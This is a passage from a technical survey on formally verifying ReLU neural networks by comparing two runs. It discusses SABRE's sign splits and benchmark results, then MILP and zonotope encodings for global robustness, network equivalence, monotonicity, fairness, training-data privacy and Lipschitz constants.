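Trying every candidate split would take many linear programs, so SABRE estimates the gain from each split by adapting BaBSR, a rule developed for single runs. The rule uses the dual of the linear program, in which nonnegative multipliers on the constraints prove a bound, as in the certificates in fractions described earlier. SABRE computes one set of multipliers in a single pass from the output back to the input, without solving the dual. This gives a valid bound written as a sum with separate terms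 for each neuron.

For a neuron whose Δy ranges over [−d, d], the hull contributes its constant, d/2, times the absolute value of the multiplier that reaches Δx. Fixing the sign of Δy removes this constant. The split can also change the terms for the neuron's two individual ReLUs and its bias. SABRE adds up these changes and splits the neuron with the largest estimated gain. The backward pass already computes all the numbers needed, so the estimate takes constant time per neuron.

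The two-neuron network worked by hand earlier shows how rough such an estimate can be. Its relaxed bound of 0.25 on Δv, the input difference of the output neuron, includes a constant of 0.075 from each hidden hull. A simplified version of SABRE's score that uses only these constants rates the two hidden neurons equally. But fixing the sign at the first neuron lowers the bound to 0.2, which is exact, while fixing it at the second leaves the bound at 0.25. The estimate is inaccurate here because fixing the sign removes the constant but also steepens the hull's edge from slope one half to slope one, which changes the best choice of inputs.

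Once the first sign is fixed and the range of Δv is recomputed, the output neuron's hull gives Δz ≤ 0.2, so a single sign split solves this problem. A single activation split, on the second copy's first hidden neuron, also lowers the maximum to 0.2 if the verifier recomputes the range. Recomputing the ranges takes longer on a larger network. Zhou and colleagues report that a full pass takes about 10 seconds per subproblem on a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, compared with 0.3 seconds for their box-shrinking method.

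### The example with the tighter range

Fukuda and colleagues motivate sign splits with a tiny example network. Splitting on the activation state of one hidden neuron gives a range of [−0.15, 0.15] for the output difference, while splitting on the sign of the difference at the same neuron gives the narrower range [−0.067, 0.15].

The second range is narrower, but it probably describes only one of the two subproblems. Both inputs range over the same domain, so swapping them turns every pair with Δy ≥ 0 into a pair with Δy ≤ 0 and flips the sign of the output difference. The other subproblem should therefore have the range [−0.15, 0.067], and the two together cover [−0.15, 0.15] again. The same happens in the two-neuron network. With the first hidden sign fixed at Δy₁ ≥ 0 and the ranges recomputed, Δv lies in [−0.125, 0.2], and with Δy₁ ≤ 0 it lies in [−0.2, 0.125].

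In that example, the sign split does not yet prove a smaller ε, but it leaves each subproblem with only one side to improve. If the requirement is ε = 0.1, the side that ends at 0.067 needs no further work.

The same symmetry could halve the search, but SABRE's printed algorithm does not use it this way. After the first split, the two subproblems are mirror images, and SABRE already computes both the minimum and the maximum in each, so solving one subproblem would be enough.

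### Results on 817 problems

The evaluation covers the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, a fully connected and a convolutional classifier of handwritten digits, and one classifier each for small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). For the image networks, both inputs lie in a box around one seed image. The box extends 2/256 to 12/256 in each direction, and δ is 1/256, 2/256 or 3/256.

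SABRE first runs its approximate verifier without any splitting, which amounts to RaVeN, and starts to split only if that fails. Fukuda and colleagues compare it with three variants that differ in the splits they make:

- ClasIS splits on activation states and scores them as if each run stood alone, much as RABBit does.
- DualIS also splits on activation states but scores them with SABRE's two-run dual.
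- RandRS splits on signs that it picks at random.

The table gives the number of problems that RaVeN solved, and the number that each splitting method solved in addition.

| Benchmark | Problems | RaVeN | SABRE | ClasIS | DualIS | RandRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 305 neurons | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 | 9 | 44 |
| Digits, fully connected, 1,034 neurons | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23 | 27 | 44 |
| Digits, convolutional, 9,518 neurons | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
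| CIFAR-10, 4,862 neurons | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28 | 31 | 8 |
| GTSRB, 6,287 neurons | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 | 23 | 9 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | 204 | 93 | 98 | 116 |

SABRE and RaVeN together solved 319 problems, or 39%. SABRE added about twice as many as either method that splits on activation states.

The last column helps separate SABRE's two ideas, splitting on the sign of the difference and choosing which neuron to split. On the collision-avoidance and digit networks, even random sign splits solved more problems than carefully chosen activation splits, so much of the gain there comes from the kind of split. On the photographs and traffic signs, random sign splits did far worse than activation splits, so SABRE depends on its choice of neuron there.

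The time limits were 420 seconds for ACAS Xu, 600 for the digits, and between 30 minutes and two hours for the other two, depending on δ. Fukuda and colleagues report the average time as a share of the limit, over the problems that at least one of SABRE, ClasIS and DualIS solved. On ACAS Xu, SABRE used 34% and the two activation methods used 88% and 89%. On CIFAR-10, SABRE was slower than both, using 75% against 72% and 69%.

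CIFAR-10 is also where the size of the perturbation matters most clearly:

| δ | SABRE | ClasIS | DualIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| 2/256 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| 3/256 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

This result fits the single-neuron case, which suggests that activation splits do better when the two runs are very close. Fukuda and colleagues give the related explanation that small differences leave little for a sign split to remove, and that their CIFAR-10 network has many more unstable ReLUs than the others, so each split improves only a small part of the bound. However, the comparison is based on few solved problems, and they do not test the explanation on a second network.

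The test on 45 problems described earlier varied how many input coordinates the perturbation could change. When the perturbation could change an eighth of them, SABRE solved 41 problems, DualIS 40 and ClasIS 39. When it could change a quarter, SABRE solved 40 and the other two solved 28 each. When it could change all of them, SABRE solved 24, DualIS 17 and ClasIS 15.

They also searched for the largest δ that each method could certify. On ACAS Xu and the fully connected digit network, SABRE often certified a positive δ where no other method did. On the traffic signs, SABRE and ClasIS each won five times. Averaged over all benchmarks, SABRE's lead over the other methods was 0.26 to 0.38 standard deviations. The paper calls this moderate, though by the usual convention it is closer to small.

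Fukuda and colleagues did not include an exact MILP among the baselines because exact methods do not scale well. That is reasonable for the hardest problems but less so for the easiest. With an eighth of the coordinates free, the problems have about 17 unstable ReLUs on average. A problem with 17 has at most 131,072 assignments, so an exact solver might well have finished many of these problems within the limit. It might also have solved the four that SABRE did not.

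### Splitting the inputs instead

A search can also split the inputs instead of the neurons. For a single run, this usually means cutting the input box in half. With two runs, requiring both inputs to lie in the same half is unsound because it excludes pairs on opposite sides of the cut. For example, if the input ranges over [0, 1] with δ = 0.1 and the cut is at 0.5, neither half contains both 0.48 and 0.52.

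*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* solves this by writing each input coordinate as a shared part plus a small part of its own. For the range [0, 1] and δ = 0.1:

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₀ + 0.05e₁
x̂ = 0.5 + 0.45e₀ + 0.05e₂

Each e varies freely between −1 and 1. The paper proves that this covers exactly the pairs that lie in the range and are at most δ apart. Splitting on the sign of e₀ gives one subproblem in which both inputs lie in [0, 0.55] and another in which both lie in [0.45, 1]. These intervals overlap so that pairs such as 0.48 and 0.52 are still covered. The search can also split e₁ or e₂, which narrows the perturbation.

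The paper proves that this search is sound, though it can reach its time limit without an answer. The number of splits varies widely. TwoSafe needed none for the properties it proved on its network with 561 inputs, which recognises human activities. On a collision-avoidance network with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, it checked whether two inputs at most 0.001 apart get the same class whenever the network gives each of them a probability above a threshold. It needed 2,838 splits (146 seconds) for a threshold of 0.99 and 168,798 (almost two hours) for 0.6. Those proofs cover only a slice of the input space. They may also hold only because no input in the slice reaches the threshold, since TwoSafe's quick check found none that does.

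### Signs first, activation states last

Sign splits and activation splits remove different parts of the relaxation, so a search could combine them by splitting on signs while this still improves the bound and on activation states afterwards. The search would be complete as long as it eventually fixed the state of every unstable neuron in both copies. Fukuda and colleagues leave this to future work. They see when to switch as the open question, and suggest that their dual could guide the decision because it contains terms for both copies and for the difference.

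In the worst case, mixing the two kinds of split also enlarges the search. Each sign of Δy leaves three joint activation states, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) appear under both signs, so fixing the sign and then both states can create six cases per neuron instead of four. For ten neurons, that is about 60 million cases instead of one million. Sign splits help only if they let the search discard subproblems early enough to offset this duplication. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that this depends on δ, so a fixed order that splits on all signs first is unlikely to be the best for every problem.

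### Passing a sign split to a MILP solver

In an exact program, splitting on the sign of Δy lets each branch include an ordering constraint on the binaries a and â. The constraint is a ≤ â where Δy ≥ 0 and a ≥ â where Δy ≤ 0. For L∞ perturbations, neither constraint can be imposed on the whole program, because the two inputs are symmetric.

One way to do this is to solve two separate programs, as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen do for brightness changes that can go either way. The other is to let the solver decide, with a third binary s for the sign. If Δy lies between l < 0 and u > 0, these constraints suffice:

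l(1 − s) ≤ Δy ≤ u·s
l(1 − s) ≤ Δx ≤ u·s
Δy − u·s ≤ Δx ≤ Δy − l(1 − s)
â − a ≤ s
a − â ≤ 1 − s

With s = 1, the constraints reduce to 0 ≤ Δx ≤ Δy and a ≤ â. With s = 0, they reduce to Δy ≤ Δx ≤ 0 and â ≤ a. Every real pair of runs satisfies them for at least one value of s, so the program stays exact. If s may be fractional, the first three lines allow the same points for Δy and Δx as the hull does, so adding s does not tighten the bound before branching starts. It does give the solver a new variable to branch on, and most solvers let the user choose which variables to branch on first.

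The extra binary is not needed at every neuron. It is most likely to help where Δy has a wide range, and it adds little where the first copy's state is already fixed.

Nobody appears to have tried this. SABRE's program has no binary variables, and VHAGaR adds only ordering constraints that hold for every allowed pair. The experiments so far also give reason for caution, since VHAGaR took longest on small L∞ perturbations and sign splits did worst at the smallest δ in the CIFAR-10 test.

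## Encodings for equivalence, monotonicity, fairness and Lipschitz constants

Global robustness compares two runs of the same network on nearby inputs. Other properties also need two copies, but the copies may have different weights, or their inputs may differ in only one feature. Each change alters the difference Δy in the first layer, which determines which constraints can be added to the program without extra work.

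| Question | What differs between the two runs | Δy in the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Global robustness | every input coordinate, by up to δ | either sign |
| Equivalence of two networks | the weights | ΔW·x₀ + Δb |
| Monotonicity | one feature, which rises by t ≥ 0 | t times the neuron's weight on that feature |
| Fairness towards a yes/no attribute | one feature, by exactly 1 | the neuron's weight on that feature |
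| Privacy of the training data | the weights, within intervals | between two linear limits |
| Lipschitz constant | every input coordinate, by a vanishing amount | either sign, measured per unit of δ |

### Two networks with different weights

Developers often compress a trained network before they deploy it, for example by rounding its weights or by pruning, which sets some weights to zero. Two networks are ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by at most ε on every input in the domain. Let the second copy have weights W + ΔW and biases b + Δb. Then

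Δy = (W + ΔW)x̂ + b + Δb − (Wx + b) = WΔx + ΔW·x̂ + Δb.

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other two add the difference introduced by this layer. Both copies receive the same input, so Δx₀ = 0, but the first layer still produces a difference Δy = ΔW·x₀ + Δb.

*ReluDiff* introduced this layer-by-layer calculation for pairs of networks, using intervals instead of a MILP. In its example, rounding the weights changes a neuron's input from 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ to 2x₁ − 2x₂, so Δy = 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂. For x₁ in [4, 6] and x₂ in [1, 5], Δy is between 0.5 and 1.1. Computing each network's output range separately and subtracting them bounds the output difference to [−25.76, 22.93]. Carrying the differences through the layers narrows this to [−0.53, 6.81].

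The benchmark compared networks with versions whose weights had 16 bits instead of 32. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, while the two single-network verifiers it was compared with each proved at most 413. For a digit-recognition network with 1,024 hidden neurons, ReluDiff took 78 seconds to complete 100 proofs, each covering changes of up to three grey levels in every pixel of one image. With 4,096 neurons, it completed only 22 of 100 proofs within the 30-minute limit per problem.

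ReluDiff bounds many unstable neurons with constants, which discards the connection between Δx and Δy. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) replaces the constants with two sloping planes, the edges of the hull that Wang and colleagues later used in their interleaved encoding. In a small example with two hidden layers, analyzing the two networks separately bounds the output difference between −21.83 and 21.12, while ReluDiff gives −3.11 to 2.56. The sloping planes narrow this to −1.97 to 1.42. Giving one hidden difference its own symbol, so that its error can partly cancel in later layers, narrows it to −1.65 to 1.18. A MILP with difference variables gets this kind of cancellation automatically, because every Δx is already a variable.

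The interleaved program for two different networks differs from the one for global robustness in three ways.

- A neuron can be stable in one copy and unstable in the other from the start, because the two copies have different bounds. If it is always active in the first copy, for example, Δx = max(−y, Δy), which gives the extra constraint Δx ≥ Δy.
- Swapping the two copies no longer gives an allowed pair, so Δy can have a fixed sign. If pruning removes only positive weights from a first-layer neuron that reads pixel values between 0 and 1, the neuron's input can only fall, and a ≥ â holds.
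- The neurons must correspond. Pruning and rounding preserve the match between neurons, but a small network trained from scratch to imitate a large one has no natural match. Padding its layers with zeros makes the equations fit, but ΔW is then about as large as W and the links are of little use.

### Exact programs for equivalence

The basic twin encoding does not need the two networks to have matching neurons. *Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions* (Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz, 2020) uses it to compare a small digit classifier with pruned versions and with smaller networks trained on its outputs. The classifier has 64 inputs and two hidden layers with 32 and 16 ReLUs, so encoding it with a pruned version takes at most 96 binaries for the ReLUs.

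They also encode whether the original network's top class is among the compressed network's k highest-scoring classes. This requires sorting, which they do with more binary variables that select the top score of the original network and the top k of the compressed one. With ten classes, that adds 10 binaries for the original network and 10k for the compressed one.

Over the whole input domain, the solver found a disagreement within a minute in every case. Some of these inputs look nothing like digits, so Kleine Büning and colleagues restricted the inputs to balls around the centres of five dense clusters of training images. For each centre, the MILP solver searches for the smallest radius at which the two networks disagree. This took between one and 30 minutes for k = 1 on a laptop with two cores. For k = 2, the search often hit the three-hour limit and returned only an interval for the radius.

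Pruning up to half of the weights left the radii roughly unchanged, while pruning 80% or 90% reduced them.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* later compared this MILP method with its own zonotope-based tool, VeryDiff, and the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN on collision-avoidance networks. The MILP method proved 16 equivalences, α,β-CROWN proved 121 and VeryDiff proved 150. On the problems that both VeryDiff and the MILP method solved, VeryDiff was typically about 7,200 times faster.

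That gap does not measure the effect of the difference variables alone, because VeryDiff is also approximate and splits the input domain, whereas the MILP is exact and links the copies only at the inputs and outputs. The comparison does not include an exact MILP with difference variables.

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that finding an input where two ReLU networks differ by at least ε is NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every pair. The problem is at least as hard as verifying one network, because if all the second network's weights and biases are zero, the difference is the first network's output.

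### When difference bounds do not help

Difference bounds help much less when checking whether two networks always choose the same class, and VeryDiff was slower here with them than without them. The first network's winning class may lead by a very small margin, so a tiny difference between the networks can change which class wins, and the program has to consider every such near tie.

The remedy resembles the confidence threshold in Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's global bound. The comparison covers only inputs to which the first network gives a probability of at least p. Classifiers usually compute probabilities with the softmax function, which is not linear, but a high probability implies a linear condition. If class c has probability p ≥ 1/2, its score s_c and any other score s_j satisfy

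s_c − s_j ≥ ln(p/(1 − p)).

For p = 0.99 the lead is at least 4.6. If no score differs by more than 2 between the two networks, the lead can shrink by at most 4 and the predicted class stays the same.

The condition also admits some inputs on which class c has a probability below p. With five classes and p = 0.9, if the logit of class c exceeds every other logit by exactly ln 9, its probability is 9/13, or about 0.69. Including such inputs can make a true property harder to prove but cannot cause a false property to be verified.

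VeryDiff tested this property on classifiers for particle jets at CERN. Pruning is attractive for these classifiers because they must run fast. VeryDiff certified 77 cases, while α,β-CROWN certified 18.

### Monotonicity

A network that estimates credit risk from income and debts should presumably not lower its estimate when debts rise and nothing else changes. To check this, let x̂₀ equal x₀ except that feature i is larger by t ≥ 0, and maximise F(x₀) − F(x̂₀). The network is monotonic in that feature exactly when the maximum is zero.

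Boetius and Leue formalise monotonicity as a property of two runs, but their printed condition only orders the values of feature i and lets the other features differ freely. Because the condition applies in both directions, two inputs with the same value of feature i would have to give the same output, whatever their other features. Only a network that ignores all the other features could satisfy this. Giving both copies of the network the same variables for the other features fixes the problem.

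In the first layer, Δy is t times the neuron's weight on feature i, so it has the same sign as that weight. Every neuron in the layer therefore gets an ordering constraint, a ≤ â for a positive weight and a ≥ â for a negative one. A zero weight gives x = x̂ and a = â. The hull also shrinks to a single triangle.

These orders can fail in deeper layers. In the two-neuron network from the worked example, raising x₁ raises y₁ and lowers y₂. The output neuron's input is v = h₁ − h₂, so both changes push v up, and the signs alone are enough to show that the output never falls. Raising x₂ raises both y₁ and y₂, which have opposite effects on v. At x₁ = 0.5, the output rises from 0.5 at x₂ = 0 to 0.625 at x₂ = 0.25, then falls to 0.25 at x₂ = 1. The network is therefore not monotonic in x₂, and an ordering constraint at the output neuron would be wrong. The ordering constraints on the two hidden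 neurons remain valid, which leaves 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 joint assignments instead of 64.

If the orders are preserved through every layer, the signs are enough to decide the question, so a MILP solver is needed only where an order is lost.

A proof that a network is monotonic can be hard to finish. Since t = 0 is allowed, the maximum is never below zero, so the solver has to bring every relaxed bound down to exactly zero. In practice one would accept a small positive tolerance or require t to be at least some positive minimum.

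A single copy of the network is enough to verify monotonicity in feature i if the domain is convex, because the property then holds exactly when the derivative with respect to feature i is never negative. Liu, Han and colleagues took this approach in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020). For a network with one hidden layer, they use a MILP to search for an input where the derivative is negative. They split deeper networks into pieces with one hidden layer and verify each piece separately, which is sound but can reject a monotonic network whose pieces are not all monotonic.

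### Individual fairness

Individual fairness requires that a network treat similar people similarly. In the simplest version, which Boetius and Leue call dependency fairness, two people count as similar if they differ only in a sensitive attribute such as sex, and both must receive the same class.

For a yes/no attribute with values 0 and 1, t is fixed at 1, so each first-layer Δy is a known constant equal to the neuron's weight on the attribute. If that weight is 0.3, Δx lies between 0 and 0.3, and the two activation states can differ only when y is between −0.3 and 0. When the network receives one input per category, changing from one category to another makes Δy the difference between two weights, which is also constant.

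Boetius and Leue use one copy of the network for each value of the attribute. With five values and n unstable neurons, the program has up to 5n binaries. One can instead solve four programs with two copies each, comparing the first value with each of the others. If the class is the same in every comparison, all five values give the same class. Checking a limit on how far the scores may move requires comparing all ten pairs, because two values can each give scores close to the first value's scores but too far from each other.

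Strict dependency fairness is possible because changing the attribute never alters a person's other features, which prevents the step-by-step walk between two classes that rules out strict global robustness. A network that never receives the attribute satisfies the property automatically. Boetius and Leue therefore consider it too simple, since withholding the attribute does not make a system fair. Income or address may reveal much the same information.

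Broader definitions of similarity also let the other features change a little. The first layer then no longer has fixed signs, as with L∞ perturbations, and the walk argument applies again. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) handles such definitions with a MILP that replaces the network's activation functions with piecewise linear upper and lower bounds. The result is an upper bound on how differently the network can treat two similar people.

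### Networks trained without one person's data

Privacy can also be checked by comparing two networks, one trained with a person's record and one trained without it. If they always give the same answer, no one can tell from the answers whether the record was in the training set. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's 2025 verifier checks this with the hyper-network described earlier.

Each weight of the hyper-network is an interval that contains its value in a whole group of retrained networks. The equation for Δy then has an unknown ΔW multiplied by an unknown x̂, which is not linear. But the outputs of hidden ReLUs are never negative, so linear limits are available:

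WΔx + ΔW_lo·x̂ + Δb_lo ≤ Δy ≤ WΔx + ΔW_hi·x̂ + Δb_hi,

where ΔW_lo and ΔW_hi contain the smallest and largest weight changes in the group, and Δb_lo and Δb_hi do the same for the biases. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original network and between 0.48 and 0.51 in the retrained ones. If the neuron it comes from outputs at most 3, this weight changes Δy by between −0.06 and 0.03.

The intervals also include mixtures of weights from different retrained networks, which no training run produced, so the result is an upper limit. Splitting the group into smaller ones narrows the intervals, and using groups of one network removes this source of error.

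The verifier looks for the highest confidence at which leaving out one training point can change the class. The classifier can return answers above that limit unchanged and add noise only to the less certain ones. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen report an accuracy loss of about 1.4%, compared with 12.7% for existing training methods that add noise to protect privacy. However, their guarantee covers one given training set and a user who sees only the predicted class, while the usual training methods protect every possible training set.

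### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant L, introduced in the worked example, gives the bound ε ≤ Lδ for every δ. If the domain is convex, L equals the largest gradient norm, because the straight line between any two inputs stays inside the domain.

Equality holds if the domain contains a line segment of length δ along which the network's output increases at rate L. For a ReLU network on a box, such a segment always exists when δ is small enough, because the steepest linear region has some width. In the two-neuron network, L = 2 and the longest such segment runs from (1/3, 1) to (8/9, 4/9). The output rises from 0 to 10/9 over a distance of 5/9, so ε = 2δ for every δ up to 5/9. For larger δ, the Lipschitz bound Lδ exceeds ε. At δ = 2, every pair of inputs is allowed and ε = 1.25, but Lδ = 4.

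The interleaved encoding turns into a program for L as δ shrinks. The two activation states of a neuron can differ only when |y| ≤ |Δy|, and this strip vanishes with δ, so one binary can serve both copies. Let Dy = Δy/δ and Dx = Δx/δ be the differences per unit of input change. With a = â, and with l and u now bounding Dy, the four inequalities from the section on shared activation states become

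l·a ≤ Dx ≤ u·a
Dy − u(1 − a) ≤ Dx ≤ Dy − l(1 − a).

The constraints force Dx = Dy when a = 1 and Dx = 0 when a = 0, which is how a ReLU acts on a gradient. The program contains one ordinary copy of the network, the equations Dyᵢ = WᵢDxᵢ₋₁ and a starting direction Dx₀ with every coordinate between −1 and 1. The program maximises the rate of change at the output. With n unstable neurons, it needs n binaries instead of 2n.

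Jordan and Dimakis's exact tool, LipMIP, is also a MILP over one copy but computes the gradient from the output back to the input. The norm of the gradient then requires absolute values, which can add a binary for each input whose gradient entry may have either sign, or up to 784 for a digit image. The problem remains hard even with half as many binaries per hidden neuron, since Jordan and Dimakis prove that even approximating L well is computationally hard in general.

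Computing an upper bound on L requires no binary variables. GROCET's substitution bound is proportional to δ, so dividing it by δ gives an upper bound on L that holds for every input. For the two-neuron network, this gives 0.25/0.1 = 2.5, while the true value is 2.

The single-copy program can also be wrong at a kink. The earlier network F(t) = relu(t) − relu(−t) equals t, so L = 1. At t = 0 both ReLUs have input zero, and the encoding lets both be active. This gives a gradient of 2, although no input near zero has this gradient. Jordan and Dimakis give a condition on the network that rules out such cases. This network violates it because both ReLUs have their kink at t = 0.

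Encoding two copies of the network avoids the problem. To test a proposed constant K, the program maximises F(x̂₀) − F(x₀) − K·r, where r is a variable constrained to be at least as large as every coordinate of |Δx₀|. Increasing r lowers the objective, so r is no larger than necessary at the optimum and the input distance needs no binaries. If the maximum is zero, K is a valid Lipschitz constant, and for the network above the program confirms K = 1. The program again needs all 2n binaries, and as with monotonicity the solver has to prove a bound of exactly zero.
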